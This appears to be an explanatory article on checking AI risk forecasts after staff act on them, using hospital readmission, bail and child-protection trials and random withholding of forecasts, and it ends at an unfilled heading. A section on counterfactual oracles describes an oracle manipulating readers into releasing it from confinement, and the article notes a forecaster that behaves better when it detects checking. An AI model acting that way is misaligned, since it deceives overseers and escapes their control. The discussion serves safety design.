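# Checking the accuracy of AI forecasts after decision makers have acted on them

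## What a forecast of the undisturbed world claims, and why outcomes cannot grade it

Many forecasts are made to prompt action. A hospital predicts which patients will soon be readmitted so that nurses can visit them at home first, and a school authority predicts which pupils will drop out so that teachers can step in. Such a forecast normally describes a *baseline world*, in which nobody sees the forecast or nobody takes the action it prompts. Once people act on the forecast, the recorded outcomes no longer come from that world. Checking the forecast's accuracy then means finding out how well it matched events that mostly did not happen.

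Social scientists argued over a version of this problem long before machine learning. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) traces the debate from Morgenstern in 1928 through Merton in 1948. The debate was about whether anyone can predict social events at all, given that a public prediction can cause or prevent the event it predicts. The current name, *performative prediction*, comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which applies it to any prediction that influences its own target. In the paper's example, a bank expects a borrower to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Predicting that a patient will be readmitted to hospital usually makes readmission less likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) uses readmission as its standard case of a self-negating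 forecast, and contrasts it with forecasts of death in hospital, which can fulfil themselves when doctors respond by withdrawing treatment. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* treats the problem as a practical obstacle for a Scottish risk score, because family doctors can already see the previous version of the score and may act on it.

### Ten thousand discharged patients

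Suppose a hospital discharges 10,000 patients, and a system forecasts a 40% risk of readmission within 30 days for 2,000 of them and a 5% risk for the other 8,000. Both figures are exactly right for patients who get no home visit, and a visit halves the risk. Nurses make visits only because of the forecast, and they reach 90% of the high-risk patients and 10% of the low-risk ones. Within each group, no other factor that affects readmission influences who gets a visit.

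Of the 2,000 high-risk patients, 1,800 get a visit, and 20% of those, or 360, are readmitted. Another 80 of the 200 who get no visit are also readmitted, which makes 440 readmissions, a rate of 22%. Among the low-risk patients, 20 of the 800 who get a visit are readmitted, as are 360 of the 7,200 who don't, for a total of 380, or 4.75%. The visits worked, since 820 patients were readmitted instead of the 1,200 who would have been without them. But for high-risk patients, the hospital's records show a forecast of 40% next to an observed rate of 22%, and an auditor who took those figures at face value would conclude that the system's forecast was nearly double the true risk.

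Statisticians describe the situation with *potential outcomes*. Write Y(0) for what happens to a patient who gets no visit and Y(1) for what happens to the same patient with a visit, each coded 1 for a readmission and 0 for none. Y(0) is the baseline outcome. Every patient has both, and the hospital observes one: Y(1) if a nurse came, Y(0) if not. Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, give the formula that links these to the recorded rate. Let π be the propensity, the probability that a patient of a given kind gets a visit. Then

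recorded rate = (1 − π) × (average of Y(0)) + π × (average of Y(1)).

For the high-risk patients, the recorded rate is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 20% = 22%. The forecast concerns only the average of Y(0), but the recorded rate also depends on π, so it changes when nurses visit a different share of patients, even if the patients and the forecast stay the same. A hospital with fewer nurses, able to visit only 30% of its high-risk patients, would record 34%, so the same correct forecast looks worse in the better-staffed hospital. Mishler and Dalmasso focus on fairness. If a new forecast changes decisions more for one group of people than for another, its error rates can diverge between the groups even though it treated them alike in the training data.

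The formula also shows that the overall readmission rate alone cannot establish whether the forecast was accurate, however many patients are recorded. If nurses visit 90% of patients, a readmission rate of 22% is consistent with a baseline risk of 40% and visits that halve it, in which case the forecast of 40% is correct and the visits prevent hundreds of readmissions. The same rate is equally consistent with a baseline risk of 22% and visits that have no effect, in which case the forecast is far too high.

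Separating them requires at least a record of who got the action, and that record is often missing. Wisconsin's education department ran a dropout early-warning system for pupils in grades 6 to 9 from 2012 to 2023. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department gave schools no guidelines on how to act on the scores and collected no systematic data on what the schools did in response.

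### What happens to the scores

Forecasters rarely compare single rates. They use summary scores, and visits distort each of the common ones differently.

*Calibration* is agreement between forecast probabilities and frequencies. For example, about 40% of the patients rated at 40% should have the event. Among the high-risk patients, the forecast probabilities and the recorded frequencies differ by 18 percentage points, but this gap is not evidence against the forecast, which is perfectly calibrated for Y(0).

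The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with lower scores better. For a high-risk patient with a true forecast of 0.40 and a recorded risk of 0.22, the expected score is 0.22 × 0.60² + 0.78 × 0.40² = 0.204. A false forecast of 0.22 would score 0.22 × 0.78² + 0.78 × 0.22² = 0.172. Without any visits, the true forecast would score better, at 0.240 compared with 0.272 for the false one. So a developer who chooses between the two forecasts by their scores on recorded outcomes will pick the false one, and will do so more reliably as the hospital gathers more data.

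The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only how well the forecasts rank patients. It is the probability that a random patient who had the event had a higher forecast than a random patient who did not, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random ranking scores 0.5 on average. Visits go mainly to the patients ranked highest and bring their risk closer to everyone else's, so AUROC falls too.

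| | If nobody got a visit | All patients, as recorded | Only patients without a visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission rate, rated 40% | 40% | 22% | 40% |
| Readmission rate, rated 5% | 5% | 4.75% | 5% |
| Readmission rate, all | 12% | 8.2% | 5.9% |
| Brier score | 0.086 | 0.077 | 0.053 |
| AUROC | 0.765 | 0.683 | 0.582 |

The overall Brier score improves from 0.086 to 0.077 when the nurses go out, even though the same data make the forecast look inflated. The score improves because readmissions have become rarer, and almost any sensible forecast gets a low Brier score on rare events. A hospital that tracked only this score would think its system had got better.

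Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect with a published model that uses hospital records. They left the model unchanged but altered the data. With one probability, they marked flagged but untreated patients as treated, and with another, they removed the bad outcomes among those patients. As both probabilities approached one, AUROC dropped substantially. In a further simulation, raising the probability of treatment by 0.16 distorted the model's recorded sensitivity (the share of bad outcomes that it flagged) by about 40% and its positive predictive value (the share of flagged patients who had the outcome) by about 65%. Hospitals can mistake such a decline for a fault in the model and retrain or drop one that still works. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes the same problem with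 warnings of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Staff respond by giving fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure holds, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk.

Scoring the forecast only on patients who got no visit works for calibration in this example, as the last column of the table shows, but fails for the other scores. The nurses visited nearly all the high-risk patients, so the 7,400 who remain are overwhelmingly low-risk. AUROC among them is 0.582, even further from the true 0.765 than the figure for all patients. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) calls the problem with scoring everyone *outcome bias*, because the action has altered some outcomes, and the problem with scoring only untreated people *selection bias*, because somebody chose whom to treat. Weighting the remaining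 patients can restore the original mix if the records contain whatever guided the choice. They do in this example, by construction, but nurses in a real hospital would also notice things that may not be in the records, such as who lives alone.

These distortions can change which model a hospital buys. Chen and colleagues derive a condition under which an AUROC that averages over treated and untreated patients is higher for the worse of two models. The condition depends on how closely each model's ranking of patients follows the size of the treatment's effect, which is unrelated to how well the model predicts Y(0).

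### Choosing the world to check against

So far the baseline world has been easy to name, because the nurses visit nobody without a forecast. Real nurses have their own opinions. Let them visit 30% of the high-risk patients on their own judgement, forecast or no forecast, and 90% once they have seen the forecast. (To keep the arithmetic simple, their own choices are again unrelated to risk within the group.) Three different numbers now describe the same 2,000 people:

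- The risk without a visit is still 40%.
- The risk if the forecast stays hidden is 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 20% = 34%.
- The risk under the care that patients actually get is 22%.

A forecast of 40% is correct for patients whom no nurse visits but six points too high for patients whose forecast nobody sees. This matters for any check that withholds some forecasts, because the rate among patients whose forecasts are withheld will be 34%, and a checker who expected 40% would wrongly reject a correct forecast. Ansari and colleagues use one symbol for the outcome when the model is absent and another for the outcome when the treatment is absent, and they measure a model's accuracy against the first.

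The number to check depends on who will use it. A nurse deciding whether to visit a patient needs the risk without a visit, and ideally the risk with one too, since the case for visiting depends on the difference between the two. A manager asking what would happen if the hospital switched the system off needs the hidden-forecast risk. Someone planning next month's beds needs the 22% figure, because it reflects how many patients will actually turn up.

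Most systems learn from old records of people whom staff were already treating as they saw fit, but users read the output as the risk without treatment. *Treatment Drop-in* (Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia, 2021) points out that offering treatment to people with high scores implicitly assumes this reading, which can be dangerous. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) retells the case of a model for pneumonia patients whose makers hoped to send the low-risk ones home. The model rated patients with asthma as low-risk because earlier asthma patients had done well under intensive care, which patients sent home would not have received. The paper raises a milder version of this concern about QRISK3, a British score for ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke that family doctors use when deciding on statins. Its developers ignored statins that patients began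 during follow-up, so a person can get a low score partly because similar people later took the drug.

Entering "no treatment" into a model that has treatment among its inputs does not give a forecast of Y(0) either. A New Zealand model in the same article gives a woman on blood-pressure medication an 11% risk of cardiovascular disease over five years. Changing only the medication input to "no" lowers the predicted risk to 8%, but this is not a reason to stop taking the medication. The likely explanation is that doctors prescribed it to people with a history of high blood pressure, which the model did not include. The 8% describes people who went untreated, while Y(0) covers everyone, including those who were treated.

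*Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) shows how much one person's estimated risk can depend on how a forecast treats later transplants. It uses data on 2,045 Dutch patients starting dialysis for kidney failure. For a 50-year-old on haemodialysis, the estimated chance of dying within ten years was 59–62% if nobody received a kidney transplant, and about 43% with transplants available as in recent years. The chance of dying before getting a transplant was about 34%. All these estimates came from the same data and, apart from some extra adjustment for the no-transplant figure, the same two facts about the patient. A checker who compared the 60% forecast with deaths recorded while transplants were available would wrongly conclude that it was far too pessimistic. The paper also cites a review of 16 models that predict time to death on dialysis. Five in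 effect estimated the no-transplant risk, with no explanation of what that meant for the numbers, and five came with no account of how transplants had been handled. Forecasts from those last five cannot be checked, however good the data, because they have no stated target.

AI safety research has mostly settled on the hidden-forecast risk as the quantity to forecast. The concern is that an *oracle*, an AI system that only answers questions, will choose answers for their effect on the reader. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) therefore proposes asking the oracle for the value that some quantity would have had if the oracle's answer had no influence on it. The paper also warns that if the answer stays hidden and the user then asks a second oracle the same question, the outcome reflects the second answer. Hospitals face the same problem when nurses lose access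 to one risk score and turn to another vendor's, because the outcomes they measure are then influenced by a different forecast.

Heitzig objects to the whole approach. Somebody who has asked a question and read the answer knows that the premise "assuming I never learn this answer" is false, so if the outcome depends on what the reader comes to believe, the answer describes the wrong world. This is a fair objection to the hidden-forecast risk, because a nurse who has read the forecast cannot go back to not having read it. The risk without a visit is different, because she can still decide not to visit after reading the number. The 40% is the risk under one of her options, and she needs it to choose between them.

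### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

A forecaster can instead predict what will happen once people have read the forecast. Evaluators can then grade the forecast directly against recorded outcomes, because it already accounts for people reading it. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose an AI predictor that forecasts the effects of its own outputs in this way, and they design its training so that those effects never serve as a reward.

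A forecast of this kind must be self-consistent, so that announcing the number p leads to an event rate of p. Sometimes no number is self-consistent. Suppose the nurses visit 90% of patients rated above 30% and 10% of patients rated below it. If the forecast for the high-risk patients is above 30%, their recorded rate is 22%. If it is lower, most of them get no visit and the rate is 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 20% = 38%. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, proved that a self-consistent prediction exists when the response is continuous, meaning that a small change in the number produces only a small change in behaviour. The nurses' threshold breaks that condition. In other cases, more than one number is self-consistent. Heitzig imagines a founder whose investors read the forecast of her start-up's success, so that announcing 10% makes 10% come true and announcing 90% makes 90% come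 true. A system that has to pick one of these forecasts also sets the start-up's chance of success.

Perdomo and colleagues turned the idea into a theory of training. A model's *performative risk* is its expected loss (its average error on some chosen measure, such as the Brier score) on the distribution of cases and outcomes that results once people use the model. A model is *performatively stable* if no other settings would do better on the data that its own use produces. One way to look for a stable model is to retrain repeatedly on the latest outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this converges when the loss function is sufficiently well-behaved and changes in the model alter the data little enough, and that it can fail otherwise. It fails with the nurses' threshold. Retraining on the first year's records lowers the forecast from 40% to 22%, the nurses stop visiting, the rate climbs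 to 38%, and the next retraining sends them out again. In each year of the low forecast, 760 high-risk patients return to hospital, up from 440 the year before.

Stability is weaker evidence than it sounds. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) informally describes a predictor as stable if the data it induces cannot refute its optimality. Suppose a visit halves a patient's risk of readmission, and nurses visit 90% of patients rated at 20% or more. A forecast of 22% for the high-risk patients is then stable, and each year's records will match it, but their risk without a visit is still 40%. A manager who mistook the 22% for the risk without a visit would think that visiting 100 of these patients prevents 11 readmissions, when it prevents 20, and might well cut the nursing budget.

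The school and hospital examples belong to a narrower class that Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, call *outcome performativity*. The forecast changes what happens to a person through a decision about that person, but it does not change the person's recorded features. Those features would change if, for example, loan applicants rearranged their finances to get a better score from the bank's model. Y(0) keeps a clear meaning here because the patient's features are the same whether or not a nurse comes.

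### Good calibration without use, good ranking with harm

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that the measures a hospital usually monitors can miss a problem or signal one that does not exist. The paper uses a deliberately simple setting in which patients differ in one yes-or-no feature, the old policy treated everybody or nobody, and the new policy treats only patients whose forecast is above a threshold.

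Their result on calibration is that a model well calibrated on data from the old policy stays well calibrated under the new one if and only if, for each kind of patient, either the treatment decision did not change or the treatment does not affect the outcome. The forecast for a given kind of patient is fixed, so it can match the recorded rate both before and after deployment only if the two rates are equal. The change in the rate is the change in the share of patients treated multiplied by the effect of treatment, which is zero only if one of the two is zero. For the high-risk patients in the running example, the change is 0.9 × (−20 points), or −18 points, which lowers the rate from 40% to 22%. If the hospital had found a readmission rate of 40% among them a year after launch, it would have learned that the nurses had not gone or that going had no effect.

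The theorem does not carry over unchanged to richer settings, which the paper leaves to future work. With many features, a single forecast value covers different kinds of patients, and changes in their outcomes can cancel out. If the system leads nurses to move their visits from one half of the 40% group to the other, with equal effect in both, the group's recorded rate stays the same even though hundreds of decisions change. Still, steady calibration after deployment does not prove success, and when a model is meant to help staff prevent the outcome it predicts, steady calibration is a reason to ask what the staff are doing.

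Measures of ranking can mislead more seriously. In the paper's example, a medical centre wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, and reserves treatment for patients with slow-growing tumours, who have better prospects. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws treatment from the people it was helping. To illustrate the effect on AUROC with invented figures, suppose there are 100 patients of each kind and all receive radiotherapy at first. Of these, 70 of the slow-tumour patients and 40 of the fast-tumour patients survive. Without treatment, only 20 of the fast-tumour patients survive. Under the new policy, 20 more patients die within six months, yet the model appears to improve, with its AUROC rising from 0.65 to 0.75, because the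 gap in survival between the two groups has widened. In the paper's numerical experiments, harmful policies raised AUROC by more than 0.1 in some cases, and this kind of harm did not depend on extreme treatment effects.

The home visits show the opposite pattern, with AUROC down from 0.765 to 0.683 and 380 fewer readmissions. Within their small setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues can tell the two cases apart from three facts: whether the predicted event is good or bad, whether the old policy treated everyone or no one, and whether AUROC went up or down. They offer this as a way to find out afterwards whether a model did damage, but do not recommend it as a method of evaluation. They also note that the monitoring plans of American and European drug regulators centre on predictive performance.

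They recommend a trial that randomly assigns caregivers access to the model and compares how the two groups' patients fare. Such a trial measures whether using the model helps, not whether its forecasts are accurate. An accurate model can be useless if no treatment works, and a crude one can still help patients. But if the hospital also computes and stores forecasts for the patients of caregivers without access, it gets outcomes that those forecasts could not have affected.

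## Withholding forecasts at random

To find out what happens when nobody acts on a forecast, a hospital can hide some of its forecasts from its own staff. The trial that van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend would do this for a limited time. A hospital can also do it permanently on a small scale, by hiding the forecasts of a few randomly chosen patients for as long as it uses the system. The procedure has six steps:

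1. Compute a forecast for every patient and store it where nobody can change it.
2. Draw lots, so that each patient has, say, a 5% chance of becoming a *withheld case*.
3. Hide the withheld forecasts from everyone who could act on them, including any other software that sorts patients by risk.
4. Record what staff do for every patient, withheld or not.
5. Wait until the period that the forecast covers is over (here 30 days), and keep the forecast hidden throughout.
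6. Score the stored forecasts of the withheld patients against what happened to them. A patient whose forecast leaked out still counts as withheld, because dropping her would make the sample less random.

Withholding forecasts at random measures the risk to patients when nobody sees the forecast. This is the same as the risk without a visit only if nurses never visit on their own judgement. If they do, a hospital that wants to know the risk without a visit has to withhold the visit itself, which places a greater burden on the patient.

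### Why the draw follows the forecast

If the hospital drew lots before making the forecasts, the forecasts for the two groups might differ in quality. A clerk who knows that nobody will read a patient's forecast may look up the patient's medical history less carefully. The withheld forecasts would then be worse than the ones nurses read, and the check would underrate the system. An AI forecaster that can tell when somebody is checking it might instead do better on the withheld forecasts, and the check would then overrate it.

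The patients whom nurses chose not to visit are a poor substitute for a lottery, because nurses have reasons for whom they skip. Suppose half of the 2,000 high-risk patients live with somebody who looks after them and have a 30% risk of returning to hospital without a visit, while the other half live alone and have a 50% risk. The forecast of 40% is right on average. The nurses have time for 1,800 visits, and the 200 patients they skip all live with somebody. About 60 of those 200 return to hospital. An auditor would calculate a rate of 30%, with a 95% interval from 24% to 36%, and reject a correct forecast. More data of the same kind would narrow the interval around the wrong number. A random draw would include both kinds of patient in about equal numbers, even if nobody had recorded who lives alone.

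### What 500 withheld patients can show

Withholding 5% of the forecasts for 10,000 patients leaves about 500 withheld cases, of which about 100 are high-risk. If 40 of those 100 return to hospital, the 95% interval extends

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100) = 9.6 percentage points

either side of 40%, from about 30% to 50%. The overall records could not exclude a baseline risk of 22% and useless visits, but the withheld patients do. They cannot rule out a baseline risk of 35%, so a forecast that was five points too high would probably pass. A hospital can narrow the interval by withholding more forecasts or collecting cases for longer, at a cost in missed visits.

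For the 400 or so low-risk patients, the interval is 5% plus or minus about 2.1 points. The Brier score and AUROC need no correction either. When computed only on patients whose forecasts were withheld, they estimate the true values of 0.086 and 0.765, because this group has the same mix of patients as the whole hospital and nobody acted on its forecasts.

Records of visits matter here too. If nurses visit 30% of high-risk patients on their own judgement, the expected readmission rate among those whose forecasts were withheld is 34%, plus or minus about nine percentage points. A sample of 100 is too small to reliably distinguish 34% from 40%, so the hospital couldn't tell from readmissions alone whether nurses were making these visits. It could tell from the visit records, which would show about 30 visits.

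### An oracle rewarded only for unread answers

AI safety researchers arrived at a similar procedure while trying to stop an oracle from choosing its answers for their effect on the reader. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017), a version of the oracle paper mentioned earlier, assumes a worst case in which at least one possible answer would lead people to release the oracle from confinement, and escape brings the highest possible reward. The paper's *counterfactual oracle* can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer.

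With some small probability, a random event that they call an *erasure* occurs. The answer then goes to an automatic system, which stores it, waits for the true value and rewards the oracle for accuracy. No person ever sees it. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only afterwards do people read the answer. The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o),

where F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, and I_E is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 if not. S is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning a score whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports its true expectation of F. One example is −(F − o)², which for a yes-or-no event is the Brier score with its sign reversed. Because only erased answers earn anything, the oracle does best by reporting the expected value of F given an erasure. Nobody reads an erased answer, so that value does not depend on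 o, and the oracle gains nothing by trying to influence it.

The same rule fixes the hospital's scoring problem. The false forecast of 22% scores better than the true forecast of 40% only when visits have changed the outcomes, so the true forecast scores better on patients whose forecasts were withheld. Scoring only 5% of cases multiplies both expected penalties by 0.05, so the true forecast still has the lower expected penalty.

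Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design by training a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. If the forecasts stayed hidden, the companies earned 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If investors and customers read the forecasts, each company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the profit forecast for it. For example, a company that would have earned 6 with its forecast hidden earned 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 if they read a forecast of 6.

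The network learned only from erased answers, and its error on them fell to zero. Its error on the answers people read stayed above zero, because a perfect forecast of the profit a company would make if the forecast stayed hidden is always too low once people have read it. For a perfect forecaster, the squared error on read answers averages about 19 across the 26 companies. A network trained on read answers would have moved towards forecasting 10.5 for the company in the example, the only number that comes true when announced (4.2 + 6.3). The simulation shows how the two errors diverge, but the network was far too simple to manipulate anyone, so the case for safety rests on the argument about rewards.

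The design works only for questions whose answers can be observed when the forecast is erased. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work, which is useful only if someone tests the treatment when an erasure occurs. Similarly, patients whose forecasts are withheld and who get no visit can be used to check forecasts of Y(0) but not of Y(1).

In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described nearly the same design as a way to train a system. Developers usually train a system on labelled examples and then deploy it on cases that may be different. Christiano suggests labelling a random subset of the deployed cases, chosen after the system has answered, and continuing to train on those. If the system cannot predict which cases will be chosen, the training cases cannot differ noticeably from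 the rest, so a system that does well on them must also do well on the others. He expects methods that use fewer resources to be good enough most of the time.

Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) makes explicit that an erasure means the system's developers use that case for training. Wei Dai adds that the answer must stay in isolated storage until it is scored, so that it cannot affect the outcome, though people may look at the question in the meantime.

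On this reading, a hospital can use the records of patients whose forecasts it withheld both to test the model and to retrain it. The test is fair because the model made the stored forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes. After scoring them, the hospital can add the same patients' records to the training data as examples of what happens when the forecast stays hidden. Retraining on these records would avoid the yearly swings in forecasts and visits described earlier. But a hundred high-risk patients are not many to train on, so the hospital would have to pool records from several years or use them to adjust an existing model.

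### Trials that hid a risk score

Courts and child protection agencies have withheld scores at random, mostly to test whether the scores improve decisions. These trials also produce the data needed to check the scores' accuracy.

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the person must pay cash bail to be released before trial. The Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risk of missing a court date and the risk of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in which court employees computed the scores for every case but gave them to the judge only for even-numbered cases. The interim analysis covers 1,891 cases.

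In this study, the random assignment came before the forecast. This probably did little harm, because the score comes from a fixed formula and only one clerk knew the pending case numbers, so prosecutors could not time a charge to get or avoid a score. But the employees who looked up the criminal histories also applied the even-digit rule, and the design relied on them to take equal care with odd-numbered cases.

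*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. The scores changed decisions modestly. Among people rated 5 for new crime, 45% were free to leave without paying when the judge had the score, compared with 58% when the judge did not. The report also concludes that the score probably did not classify risk well. Among people who spent at least a day out of jail, those with higher scores missed court dates only slightly more often.

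*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 first arrests from a similar trial in Utah. When the score was hidden, judges released only about 18% of defendants without bail. Outcomes in that group therefore reflect the judges' usual practice, but people normally read a risk score as the risk if the court takes no action. As the paper points out, nobody observes what the defendants who got cash bail would have done without it. The researchers could at least try to adjust for the judges' reasons, because the judges decided from paper files, without a hearing, and the researchers had everything in those files.

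*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) used hidden scores to check a model directly. The trial covered 4,681 children reported to a child protection agency in Colorado, where teams of social workers decide which families to investigate. A tool gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal to foster care within two years. The tool did not show scores for families in the control group, but its developers kept those scores on file. Grimon and Mills compared the hidden scores with hospital records that the developers did not have. Control-group children with higher scores later had more hospital visits of kinds associated with maltreatment. Making the scores available cut injury-related admissions by 21%, so the same comparison among families whose scores were available would have mixed the accuracy of the score with the effect of showing it.

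This check supports the model's ranking of children but not the probabilities that the tool displayed, such as 48% for a score of 20. Those probabilities would have been harder to check because the tool became available for every new report after the 17-month trial. If a control-group child was reported again after the trial but before the two years were up, workers could see the child's score.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors had a risk score, they placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care, and later reports of maltreatment fell. An auditor who relied on cases with visible scores would probably have concluded that the scores overstated the danger to those children.

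### Withholding the action instead

A trial at Michigan Medicine, a university medical centre, randomly assigned 876 of 1,518 patients to get a follow-up phone call after discharge. The other 642 were the control group. The hospital withheld the call from them but not the forecast, so their outcomes show the risk without a call. Within 30 days, 19.3% of the control group and 17.4% of those assigned a call had an unplanned readmission.

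The hospital wanted to know whether a new model from the software company Epic predicts readmission better than the LACE index, an older score it already used. The standard method compares the models' AUROCs using only the control group. Chen and colleagues estimate that this method would need a trial of more than 1,000 patients to reach 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting that the new model is better. Their method, *nuisance parameter weighting*, reached the same power with about 200 patients, because it also uses the patients who got calls.

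Computing the AUROC for Y(0) requires knowing which kinds of patient would return to hospital without a call and which would not. The control group shows this directly. In the treated group, calls prevented some readmissions, so the method reconstructs the two sets of patients in two ways and averages the results.

One way is to estimate each patient's baseline risk, ω, with a model fitted to the control group. If μ₀ is the average baseline risk, each treated patient gets a weight of ω/μ₀ among those who would return without treatment and (1 − ω)/(1 − μ₀) among those who would not. In the home-visit example, μ₀ is 12%, so a high-risk patient has a weight of 0.40/0.12 = 3.3 among the returners and a low-risk patient has a weight of 0.05/0.12 = 0.42. High-risk patients then make up two-thirds of the returners (800 of 1,200), as they would if nobody got a visit.

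The other way starts from the treated patients' actual outcomes and removes the treatment's estimated effect. If all 10,000 patients got a home visit, 400 high-risk and 200 low-risk patients would be readmitted. The visits lower the risk by 20 percentage points for high-risk patients and 2.5 for low-risk patients, so they prevent 400 and 200 readmissions. Adding these back gives 800 and 400, which are again the correct numbers.

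The arithmetic is exact if the baseline risks and treatment effects are right, but the hospital has to estimate both. They are called nuisance parameters because they are needed only to calculate the AUROC. Errors in them carry over into the result. The first way in effect grades one model against another, so it gives the highest AUROC to whichever candidate ranks patients in the same order as the estimated baseline risks, even where those estimates are wrong. In a trial of 200 patients, the baseline risk estimates would come from about 85 controls, of whom about 16 returned to hospital.

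High power is also weak evidence that the method is accurate. Averaging the AUROCs of the treated and control groups reached 80% power with about 500 patients, even though that average can favour the worse model. Chen and colleagues provide better evidence from a test on data from 15,806 patients with urinary tract infections. Laboratories had tested each infection for resistance to two antibiotics, so the researchers knew both potential outcomes for each patient. With samples of up to 1,000 patients, nuisance parameter weighting ranked candidate models more accurately than using the control group alone. The researchers advise anyone using the method to examine the quality of the estimates first.

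### Drawing lots for patients, teams or weeks

People can remember a forecast after the case it was made for. In the Colorado trial, the agency received an average of 2.2 reports about each child, and workers who saw a family's score in March might remember it in June. Grimon and Mills therefore randomly assigned each household once to have its scores shown or hidden, and kept that assignment for all later reports. The Utah trial did the same for each defendant. An earlier child protection trial randomized by day and team, so a family could have its score hidden one month and shown the next. The problem is worse for a hospital that withholds only 5% of its forecasts. If it randomizes again at every discharge, there is a 95% chance that the nurses saw the first forecast for a patient whose second is withheld.

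Hiding all forecasts from some teams or sites keeps staff from applying what they learn from one patient to another. But patients of the same team tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional patient provides less information. If each team has 100 high-risk patients and 2% of the variation in readmission is between teams, 100 withheld patients from one team provide about as much information as 34 drawn individually, and the interval widens from 9.6 points to almost 17. With only one such team, the hospital could not measure the variation between teams, and might mistake an unusual team for a bad forecast.

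A hospital can also switch the forecasts off for everyone during randomly chosen weeks. This is technically simple, since nobody has to hide one patient's forecast while showing another's. But the result depends on what else happened in those weeks, such as a wave of influenza, and staff still remember the forecasts from the weeks before. If the hospital also pauses the action, it has to give the people who carry it out other work. Chen and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer a randomised trial, in which the calling team stays equally busy.

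For a permanent check, the best compromise is usually to choose at random, once per patient, whether to withhold forecasts, and to apply that choice to later discharges too. The main weakness is that the same nurses look after the patients whose forecasts are withheld and everyone else.

### When staff learn the model's habits

Nurses who read some 1,900 high-risk forecasts learn what sort of patient gets one. They may then start visiting similar patients without being told to, including patients whose forecasts were withheld. If they visit half of the high-risk patients in this withheld group, the readmission rate for all its high-risk patients falls to 30%, and a correct forecast of 40% looks ten percentage points too high. The Colorado workers could have learned this way, because they had access to nearly all the information the model used and the same teams handled both groups of families.

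The hospital can check for this problem in its visit records. Before launch, it can compute forecasts for a few months without showing them, and note how often nurses visit the patients whom the model rates as high-risk. If nurses later visit high-risk patients whose forecasts are withheld more often than before launch, they may be applying the model from memory. A new hospital policy could have the same effect, so it helps to compare experienced nurses with new hires who have seen few forecasts.

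Staff also need to know, as the Colorado workers did, that forecasts are withheld at random. Otherwise they may take a blank screen as a sign of low risk.

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, analyse a different kind of influence between cases. In one of their models, a judge is more likely to follow a score the more often she sees one. Suppose she follows it 60% of the time if she sees it in half of her cases and 80% of the time if she always sees it, and that it recommends bail 30 percentage points more often than she would set it on her own. A trial that shows her the score in half of her cases would find that it raises her use of bail by 18 points, but showing it in every case would raise it by 24. If the trial showed her the score in 95% of her cases, it would underestimate the effect of always showing it by only 0.6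 points.

Under other assumptions, a half-and-half trial overestimates the effect instead. This happens if the judge can respond to only a limited number of high-risk ratings and starts ignoring them when there are too many. Raji and Liu also used the Dane County data to simulate several judges, and found that changing how often each judge saw the score could alter the estimated effect on decisions up to tenfold for some groups of defendants. They assumed how the judges would behave, so the results show only how large the problem could be.

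In these models, a judge without a score decides as she always did, so the outcomes of cases with withheld scores can still be used to check accuracy. Raji and Liu mention that judges might infer the hidden score, which would be a problem, but they do not model this in detail.

Raji and Liu also explain why a common check can miss influence between cases. Imai and colleagues tested for it in Dane County by reshuffling which cases had a visible score, and found nothing significant. But reshuffling keeps the overall share of visible scores the same. If the judge responds to that share rather than to the order of cases, every reshuffled version looks like the original and the test finds nothing. Raji and Liu recommend *two-level randomisation*, which varies the share between decision makers. A hospital could show one group of teams 95% of the forecasts, another group half of them, and a third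 none. If nurses visit high-risk patients whose forecasts were withheld more often in teams that see more forecasts, they are learning which patients the model tends to rate as high-risk.

### Testing whether forecasts change outcomes at all

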